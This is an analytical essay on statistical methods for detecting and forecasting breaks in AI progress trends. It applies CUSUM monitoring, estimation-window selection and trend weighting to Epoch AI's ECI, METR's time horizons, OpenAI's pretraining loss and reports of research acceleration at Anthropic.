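The mathematics index is the best evidence that the acceleration is not purely an artefact. It contains only mathematics, so a shift from other subjects towards mathematics cannot explain its acceleration. Epoch AI also estimated the difficulty and steepness of each question separately, which avoids some of the problems of treating a whole benchmark as one item. Progress in mathematics therefore probably sped up. It is far less certain that progress in general sped up as much, and Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have seen the same change.

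An analyst could test whether the acceleration is an artefact by re-estimating the ECI without its mathematics and programming benchmarks, or with only the benchmarks that have scores from both before and after 2024. The acceleration should remain if it is general, and shrink or disappear if it is an artefact. If it is mostly confined to checkable tasks, the 14-point slope may be right for forecasting progress on those tasks but too steep for everything else. Adding benchmarks from other fields could then flatten the ECI trend even if the models' progress had not slowed.

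## Recognising a new break from its first few points

The tests described so far apply to a finished series, but the breaks claimed in 2026 were only a few months old, and anyone following them had to test again with every new model. Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely, and certain if the testing never stops. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* that someone who tests a running total after each reading at the usual 5% level has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in five tests, 19% in ten and 25% in twenty.

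### Adding up forecast errors

Sequential monitoring raises the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm stays at a chosen level however long the monitoring lasts. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) developed it for regressions in *Monitoring Structural Change*. One of their methods is a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The analyst fits a line to m readings from a period with no suspected break, forecasts the next reading and records the error. The analyst then adds that reading to the data, refits the line and forecasts the one after it. Because the line itself is uncertain, the analyst divides each error by a factor slightly above 1 to get a scaled error, w. After k new readings the sum is

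S = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k

and the alarm goes off when

|S| > σ × √((m + k) × (a² + ln((m + k)/m)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise around the original line, and a² sets the false-alarm rate. In large samples, setting a² to 5.99 gives a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel if the trend has not changed, but if progress has sped up, the forecasts are repeatedly too low and the sum climbs.

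On the ECI, for example, reasoning models set 11 records between September 2024 and 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. A line fitted to these records rises by 13.4 points a year, with a σ of 1.07 points. The table compares the next two records with this line.

| Record | Released | Forecast | Score | Scaled error | Sum | Alarm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 161.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.1 |
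| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.8 | 162.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 9.6 |

Both models exceeded their forecasts, but the sum is only about a quarter of the level that triggers an alarm. The boundary is approximate because 11 readings give only a rough estimate of σ, and errors in a frontier series are not independent.

### False alarms against delay

A lower boundary would detect a real break sooner but would also produce more false alarms from noise. The next table shows how many new records the CUSUM would need to cross the boundary if the ECI's slope had changed just after March 2026. It assumes that the noise cancels out and that a new record arrives every 50 days, close to the average since September 2024.

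| Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Slope doubles | Slope rises by half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 records (5 months) | 5 records (8 months) |
| 5% | 4 records (7 months) | 7 records (12 months) |
| 1% | 5 records (8 months) | 8 records (13 months) |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 20% to 1% delays detection by two or three records. The size of the break affects the delay about as much. Part of the delay comes from refitting the line, because each new record pulls it towards the new trend and makes the next error smaller. An analyst could freeze the old line instead, but would then have to allow for any error in its slope, whose effect grows with every month of extrapolation.

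One model can hardly set off this alarm. To do so alone, GPT-5.5 Pro would have had to beat its forecast by more than ten points, or about nine months of progress. This is sensible because a single reading can easily be two or three points off, but a forecaster who waits for the alarm will keep using the old trend for at least several months after a real break.

### How long economists took to notice faster productivity growth

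Growth in US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, slowed in about 1973 and picked up again in about 1995. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2007) compared these dates with the long-run forecasts that economists published at the time. The forecasts changed gradually in both episodes. After the pickup, most forecasters did not raise their long-run estimates by much until the end of the 1990s.

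Even careful economists could be slow to recognise the change, because productivity growth varies from quarter to quarter by far more than its trend had shifted, which was a little over one percentage point a year. Edge, Laubach and Williams found that a Kalman filter described the forecasts very well. In its simplest form, the filter moves the estimated trend by a fixed share of the latest forecast error. A small share reduces the effect of noise but makes the estimate slow to adapt. For example, a forecaster who each year closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the estimate and the new trend has closed only 41% of the original gap after five years.

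Productivity growth then slowed again in about 2004. The fast era lasted less than a decade, and forecasters took about half of that time to recognise it. They could be similarly late to recognise a trend in AI. At the delays of 7 to 12 months in the middle row of the table, a two-year trend would go unrecognised for 30% to 50% of its duration.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company has its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. On this index Mythos Preview was far above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic estimated the speed-up for different break dates, two of which were:

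| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by ten weeks more than doubles the estimated speed-up. In the second row, Mythos Preview is the only model after the break, so the new slope is little more than the steepness of the step up to that model. The same data could therefore be described as either a 4.28-fold acceleration or a one-off jump.

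Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, did not strengthen the case for a break. It scored 1.0 point above the line through the company's models up to Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not enter Anthropic's frontier series and could not lower the estimated slope. It may not be strong evidence against a break either, because Mythos Preview is probably a much larger model.

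In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the ECI. Anthropic could also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep doing. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times larger. AI could be learning general skills for long tasks, in which case the acceleration should continue. Or AI could be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

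Todd finds the first two most plausible and doubts that productivity is the cause. Anthropic staff estimated in an informal survey that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Todd cites an outside estimate of 1.6 times. He calculates that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, because research also needs compute. The timing is also wrong, because any help in developing Mythos Preview came from earlier, weaker models.

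To confirm an acceleration, Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend. They were slightly above it, as the CUSUM table shows. Mythos Preview was probably close to Epoch AI's trend. Outside estimates converted its score to about 161 on the public scale, and the line Epoch AI later fitted was at 159.5 when Anthropic announced the model.

### The ECI trend as a forecast

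Epoch AI's line for reasoning models uses records up to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so its values after that date are forecasts. By 13 August the line was at 164.5 (90% interval 161.2 to 169.9), and the best score was still 162.5.

The forecast did not fail, because the interval applies only to the next model that sets a record. Between records, the best score stays flat while the trend line rises by 1.2 points a month. About 20 models came out in those nine weeks. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, scored 161.6 on 24 July, when the interval's lower limit was 160.5. The lack of a new record would have become a reason to suspect a break in the second half of September. By then the standing record of 162.5 was below the lower limit, and the wait for a new one would have been the longest since reasoning models appeared.

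More recent evidence also points to a steady trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR research note of 5 December treats the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, as having shown no break. These are the values that a new record has to be compared with:

| Date | Trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
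| 1 October 2026 | 166.4 | 163.0 to 172.1 |
| 3 December 2026 | 168.8 | 165.2 to 175.0 |
| 1 January 2027 | 169.9 | 166.2 to 176.4 |

The intervals are so wide that a large change in slope could go undetected for months. If the slope had doubled in June, a typical new record would not have exceeded the upper limit until mid-November. If it had halved, a typical record would not have fallen below the lower limit until mid-December. Steady ECI growth in early December is therefore good evidence against an acceleration much bigger than a doubling, but weak evidence against anything smaller.

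### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the analyst takes the probability that the model gave to each actual next token (a word or part of a word) in a test text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction.

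In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines that meet in February 2026 to the data in METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the faster rate it fell by about 0.12 in nine months, more than in the previous three years. This means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 12% in those nine months.

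Only a few of the 13 models come after the break, and the fit leaves out an internal OpenAI model that would have extended the series. The number of separate pretraining efforts could be even smaller, because models with different names can come from the same effort. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) describes two efforts, one that produced a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, and one behind GPT-6.2 Astra, five or six months later.

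gw uses these to propose a less dramatic explanation than a lasting acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described Spud as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The company also had compute that it had not been able to use. On this account the steep stretch is a catch-up, and it should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The shape of the data fits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that GPT-5.5 was only about level with the older GPT-4.5.

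The flat part may also be partly due to measurement. Mowshowitz is concerned that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. That would hide progress in 2023 and 2024 and exaggerate the later speed-up, but it would not affect the recent slope. The test set is also small and consists of code. A developer who put more code into the training data could lower this loss without improving the model's predictions of other text.

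A real break in loss is not necessarily a break in capability. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the two capability indices did not. In its December note, METR hypothesises that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. The reverse happened in 2024, when the ECI sped up while loss stayed flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

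OpenAI could help to confirm the break by reporting the loss per character instead of per token, and on text other than code. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training compute, which would show whether the company had become more efficient or had only used more compute. Another company's curve would also help, and Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A break at OpenAI alone would favour gw's explanation, while a similar bend at both companies would be harder to explain by OpenAI's backlog. The most useful evidence will be OpenAI's next one or two large pretraining runs.

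### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results of 11 weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

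The main measurement is again the AECI. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so at the lower end the choice of method matters more than the statistical error. The new slope is about 29 points a year. In April, Anthropic calculated almost exactly the same slope with the break at Opus 4.5, and more than twice that with the break at Opus 4.6. The results from later models therefore support the lower of the two estimates for Mythos Preview.

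The series after the break contains a year of Anthropic's releases and several unreleased models, but not all of them are separate pieces of evidence. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by less than two points, and infers that each pair comes from the same pretrained model. dprkay also finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. METR had rejected a jump with no change of slope, but not this combination.

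Epoch AI's scores allow a rough outside check. The highest ECI score among Anthropic's models rose by 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The five record scores from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 give a slope of 18.5 points a year, 1.4 times the earlier rate. Without Fable 5, the slope is 14.3, only slightly above the earlier rate. This doesn't contradict METR, because Epoch AI's data contain neither Mythos Preview nor the unreleased models. But the public evidence for the break depends mostly on one model.

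The cause is also disputed. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI's help with research, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

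nostalgebraist gives a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's did not speed up by a similar factor until late 2025. Each company has accelerated once, but the ECI frontier has not accelerated twice, because Anthropic's faster trend mainly let it catch up with OpenAI. The second break could then have come from Anthropic adopting large-scale reasoning training a year later. METR's own figure is lower, at 1.4, when it includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

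These explanations lead to different predictions. If AI assistance is the main cause, other companies with similar tools should also speed up, and Anthropic's slope should keep rising as the tools improve. If the cause is a late start on reasoning training, Anthropic should continue at its new pace and OpenAI should show no second break. The overall frontier provides the best data for telling them apart, since a company that was only catching up would stop gaining on it. So far the ECI data fit the catch-up explanation better, although a 1.4-fold change that began a year ago could easily not show up in them.

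### Counting discoveries

Benchmarks and loss are indirect measures of what AI can do. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a METR note of 14 August, Cunningham and Rush (2026) instead use public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have raised the rate of discovery.

Here each point after a possible break is a count of events in a period rather than a model, and small counts are noisy. Suppose a field averages five discoveries a quarter, and they occur independently. Even if the rate doesn't change, any given quarter has a 3% chance of producing ten or more, and the chance of at least one such quarter in two years is 23%. If the rate doubled, nearly half of all quarters would still have fewer than ten. A CUSUM suits these data well because it adds up several moderately high quarters that would not be convincing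 separately.

Such counts also depend on how many people are looking. When a new model comes out, its users may try it on every well-known open problem at once, which produces a burst of results and then a lull. Security researchers may report more flaws because they run more searches, or because a company starts paying for reports. Solved problems also differ in importance, but each adds one to the count.

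The evidence for a lasting rise in discoveries would be stronger if the rise continued for several quarters after the first burst, and if it were larger in fields where researchers use AI heavily than in similar fields where they don't. It would also help to separately count the discoveries in which AI did the main work. If these increase while other discoveries hold steady, AI is adding to the total, but if the others fall by the same amount, researchers have changed their tools without yet making discoveries any faster.

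## Choosing a forecast when a break is suspected

Forecasters often have to make a prediction before the data can show whether a trend has changed. If they fit a single line across a real break, its slope will be biased, meaning wrong on average. Fitting only the data from after the suspected break avoids that bias, but the slope then has high variance, because it depends on a few noisy measurements and could be far off in either direction.

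### The two errors in METR's data

The table uses the 13 frontier models in METR's version 1.0 data to show how the balance shifts as more measurements become available. It gives the typical error in the slope, in doublings per year, for forecasts made in December 2024 and November 2025. The middle column assumes the slope rose to 2.64 in January 2024, and the last column assumes it never changed.

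| Data used | Typical error if the slope changed | Typical error if it never changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, all 8 models | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| December 2024, the 4 models of that year | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| November 2025, all 13 models | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| November 2025, the 9 models since January 2024 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

In December 2024, the long line, fitted to all the data, was clearly safer. The short line would have been only slightly better if there had been a break, but 15 times worse if there had not. By November 2025 the short line was safer, because its error was at most 0.30, while the long line's could be 0.70.

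These figures assume that the models' errors are independent and that the break date is known, although January 2024 stands out only because it fits best in hindsight. The true error of the short line is therefore larger than 0.18.

Averaging the slopes of the two lines can give a better forecast than either line alone. If the slope did change, a forecaster who used the average in December 2024 would have had half the bias of one line and half the noise of the other, with a typical error of 0.55.

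### How much old data to keep

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that forecasters should often keep some data from before a break, even if they know exactly when it happened. More old data is worth keeping when the break is small, when few readings have arrived since, and when readings became noisier after it.

The simplest case is a quantity whose growth in each period scatters around an average, where the average jumps once. Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, derive the expected squared error of a forecast for the next period. In units of the noise variance, it is

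expected squared error = 1 + λ² × (old / (old + new))² + 1 / (old + new)

"Old" and "new" are the numbers of readings used from before and after the break, and λ is the size of the break divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The 1 is the noise in the future reading, which no method can remove. Adding old readings increases the second term, the squared bias, and reduces the third, the variance. The table shows how many old readings give the lowest total.

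| Size of break (λ) | With 4 new readings | With 12 new readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | All of them | 24 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None | None |

Old readings help only if the change in growth is no larger than about the noise in a single period.

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the size of the break from the same few readings. In December 2024, the slope since January was 2.20 and the slope of the full series was 1.83, a gap of 0.37. In later data, the new slope was 0.81 above the full-series figure, so anyone who calculated the best window in December 2024 would have kept far too much old data. Pesaran and Timmermann found a similar problem in their simulations, where calculating the best window from the estimated break generally did slightly worse than dropping everything before the estimated date.

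They also compared other methods on simulated series of 100 to 200 readings. Without a break, using all the data worked best, though no alternative was more than about 3% worse. With a small break, averaging forecasts from many starting points or choosing the starting point by cross-validation worked better than estimating the date of the break. With a large break, the date was easy to find, and methods that estimated it first did best. METR's series has a tenth as many readings, so the small-break results apply even to a fairly large break in it.

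Pesaran and Timmermann's cross-validation method compares starting points by their forecast errors on the last quarter of the data, which is about three models in METR's series. The root mean square error on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.63 doublings for lines starting in 2019 and 0.45 for lines starting in 2024. Without Opus 4.5, the errors are 0.40 and 0.41. The choice of window therefore depends on Opus 4.5, as does the evidence for the break.

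### Averaging over starting points

Averaging forecasts avoids having to choose a break date. The forecaster fits a line to the data from each possible starting point onwards, extends every line to the target date and takes the mean. Recent data points are included in every fit and old ones in only a few, so the average leans towards the recent trend.

Pesaran and Pick prove that, in their simple model, averaging forecasts from estimation windows of different lengths always has less bias than using one window covering the whole series. In their examples with 100 readings, averaging raised the expected squared error by about 1% of the noise variance when there was no break. When the break was as large as the noise, averaging lowered the error by roughly a third of that variance. Averaging also beat the usual approach, which is to find the break with the Bai-Perron method and use only the data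 after it, unless the break was at least as large as the noise. On weekly returns from 20 stock-index futures, averaging had the lowest error overall, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

The table shows the method applied to METR's data. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest at least two to three readings per estimated parameter, so every window contains at least six models. Each forecast extends the fitted line to November 2026.

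| First model in the window | Models | Slope, doublings per year | Growth over two years | Forecast for November 2026, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13 | 1.94 | 15-fold | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 12 | 1.90 | 14-fold | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 11 | 2.12 | 19-fold | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 2.42 | 29-fold | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 2.64 | 39-fold | 23 |
| o1-preview | 8 | 2.72 | 44-fold | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 7 | 2.65 | 39-fold | 24 |
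| o1 | 6 | 2.59 | 36-fold | 22 |
| Average (in logarithms) | – | 2.37 | 27-fold | 17 |

The average is weighted toward 2024, since four of the eight windows start in that year, which had many records. With one window for each starting year from 2019 to 2024, the average slope falls to 2.14, or 19-fold growth over two years.

The reported time horizon in November 2026 was about 40 hours, above every forecast in the table. Part of the gap may come from the new tasks that METR introduced with that measurement. But if the trend had sped up, averaging would be expected to give a forecast that is too low, because it includes windows that are mostly old data.

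### Weighting the two trends

A forecaster can instead take the two main candidates, one line since 2019 and one since 2024, and weight them by the probability of a break, p:

slope = p × 2.64 + (1 − p) × 1.94

Over two years, the slower slope gives 15-fold growth and the faster one 39-fold. Averaging the two slopes with equal weights gives a slope of 2.29, or 24-fold growth. Because the slopes are logarithmic, 24 is the geometric mean of the two growth factors. Their ordinary mean is 27.

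The earlier BIC comparisons can be converted into rough probabilities of a break. For the 13 models, the kink's BIC was 3.2 points better than the single line's, which turns even prior odds into an 83% probability of a break. Without Opus 4.5, the single line's BIC was 0.3 points better, and prior odds of 4 to 1 against a break then give a probability of 18%. With both slopes held fixed, the 83% probability gives two-year growth of 33-fold, and the 18% probability gives 18-fold. Changing the prior and dropping one model therefore affects the forecast almost as much as switching between the two trends.

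Adding the ECI as a second vote for a break would overstate the probability, because it overlaps too much with METR's data.

The forecaster also has to choose a starting level. Opus 4.5's measured time horizon was 289 minutes in November 2025, when the trend line fitted to data since 2019 was at 166 minutes. At the slower slope, the forecast for November 2027 is 71 hours starting from the measurement and 41 hours starting from the line. The measurement may be high by chance, while the line is too low if progress has sped up. In METR's version 1.1, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate, and ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens such intervals by a further 14%.

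A weighted average is a poor substitute for showing both trends. If growth will be either 15-fold or 39-fold, as the two trends predict, a forecast of 24-fold will be wrong either way. Both trends also assume that the trend will not change during the forecast period, as do the results of Pesaran and Timmermann and of Pesaran and Pick. That is a strong assumption over two years for a series that may already have broken once, so the forecast range should extend beyond both trends.

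### When one error costs more than the other

All these methods are designed to minimize squared error, which penalizes a forecast that is one doubling too high as much as one that is one doubling too low. For many decisions, one of these errors is worse than the other.

Suppose a regulator wants safeguards in place before AI agents can do a month of work, and the safeguards take 18 months to build. Starting from Opus 4.5's measurement, agents reach that point in November 2027 on the faster trend and in July 2028 on the slower one, so the regulator must begin by May 2026 or January 2027 respectively. An investor deciding when to buy equipment that only such agents could use faces the same two arrival dates, but loses more by acting too early, unlike the regulator, for whom being late is worse. The costs in the table are invented.

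| Decision | Cost if the slow trend holds | Cost if the fast trend holds | Expected cost at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator plans for the fast trend | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Regulator plans for the slow trend | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Investor plans for the fast trend | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Investor plans for the slow trend | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Planning for the fast trend is cheaper on average when its probability is above

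cost of being early / (cost of being early + cost of being late)

The threshold is 9% for the regulator and 91% for the investor. Both probabilities calculated above, 18% and 83%, are between these thresholds, so the regulator should plan for the fast trend and the investor for the slow one. Neither needs to determine whether the break is real.

If the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size, the best single number to plan on is a percentile of the forecast. When each doubling of underestimate does four times as much harm as each doubling of overestimate, the best choice is the 80th percentile, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

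The choice of which data to use can also depend on whether underestimates or overestimates do more harm. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that their methods work with loss functions other than squared error. In the cross-validation on METR's last three models, the lines starting in 2019 were too low every time, while those starting in 2024 were too high twice and too low once. The 2024 start has less than half the loss of the 2019 start if underestimates are weighted four times as heavily as overestimates, and about twice the loss if the weights are reversed.

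### The case for caution

People tend to announce a break just after an unusually high reading, so the first estimate of a new slope is usually too steep. Anthropic's highest figure for Claude Mythos Preview was a 4.28-fold speed-up, but after six more months of data, METR's estimate for the company was 1.9-fold. Forecasters who expected compute to keep doubling every 3.4 months were off by a factor of almost a thousand within eight years. A fast trend may also come from a temporary catch-up, in which case even a correctly measured slope gives a bad forecast.

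A trend on a benchmark may not carry over to the work that people care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from ECI scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. By the same comparison, the forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly accelerating progress, was more than 100 times too high.

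A constant gap of that kind does not change the slope, so it is not evidence against a break. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but someone forecasting real research work has reason to give the faster trend less weight than someone forecasting performance on benchmark tasks.

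### The case for acting early

Waiting for proof of a break also has a drawback, since a sequential alarm with few false positives can take 7 to 12 months to detect a real one. If time horizons double every 4.5 months, they grow three- to sixfold during that wait.

Some decisions also depend on whether a break has occurred. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but the company has told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it.

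The confidence interval around METR's estimate includes two, so the data cannot show whether Anthropic has passed the threshold. If Anthropic had to wait until the whole interval was above two, it could spend a long time past the threshold before acting.

Cotra also argues that a doubled slope could be the start of something larger. Overall progress depends on computing power as well as research, so she estimates that better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as researchers' time, and in her simple model AI must therefore be speeding up the researchers four- to ninefold. Because new ideas get harder to find, she puts the current figure at around ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally. Better models would then speed up research further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential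 RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

This argument depends on AI having caused the speedup, which is disputed. If Anthropic was mainly catching up on reasoning training, that catching up would not make progress speed up further. But preparing too late would do much more harm if Cotra is right, so someone responsible for safety could reasonably prepare for compounding growth even while thinking it less likely than not.

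### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. With the two slopes used in this section, that median is equivalent to putting about a quarter of the weight on the faster trend.

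Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in March, after METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She did not take the number literally, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

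She gave another reason to expect faster growth at long task lengths. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but a project that takes months is often a collection of shorter tasks. An agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself.

In early December, the reported 40 hours was between her two forecasts, 0.7 doublings above the original median and 1.3 doublings below 100 hours. Growth from Opus 4.5's task length to 40 hours implies a doubling time of about four months, compared with the 5.7 months needed for the original forecast and 3.0 for the revised one. Faisal cites a report in The Information that task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

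Cotra was therefore right to raise her forecast, but so far she appears to have raised it too much. A steady path from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours to 24 hours would have reached 6.4 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, which is inside that model's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The Opus 4.6 result was thus consistent with her old forecast, but she raised her estimate by two doublings because of it and some less formal evidence. The 40-hour figure is itself uncertain by about a factor of two, and METR could still report a higher one before the year ends.

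In January she extended the recent trend of 15.5 points a year without adjustment and forecast an ECI of 169 at the end of the year. Epoch AI's later trend line reaches 169.9 on 1 January 2027, so her forecast still looks accurate.

### What a published forecast should state

Readers can check a forecast only if they know which choices produced it. A complete statement for the METR example, written in November 2025, would contain:

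- **Data and start date:** METR's version 1.0 frontier series, 13 models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.
- **Rival fits:** 1.94 doublings a year since 2019, and 2.64 since January 2024, a date chosen because it fits best.
- **Starting level:** the 289 minutes measured for Opus 4.5.
- **Weights:** 50% on each trend.
- **Forecast:** 115 hours in November 2027, with 71 hours on the slower trend and 187 on the faster one.
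- **What would change the weights:** the best time horizon in November 2026, which should be 18 hours on the slower trend and 29 on the faster one.

The last item needs a rule for how much to change the weights. If the starting measurement and the new one each have a typical error of half a doubling, a reading of 23 hours leaves the weights at 50%. A reading of 40 hours raises the weight on the faster trend to 75%, a reading of 70 hours raises it to 90%, and a reading of 8 hours lowers it to 10%. Writing the rule down in advance makes it harder to overreact to a single model's result.

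The statement should also give the reasons for each revision, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) does. The update reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. (An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) The reasons it lists include newly measured models and a switch to METR's version 1.1. Version 1.1 made the trend steeper without any change in the models, so part of the revision may reflect the change in measurement rather than faster progress. Separate dates for the two changes would show how much of the revision came from each.

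Forecasters should also state what happens if the measuring instrument changes before the target date. If the forecast starts from version 1.1's estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, the same reading of 40 hours raises the weight on the faster trend to 71% instead of 75%.
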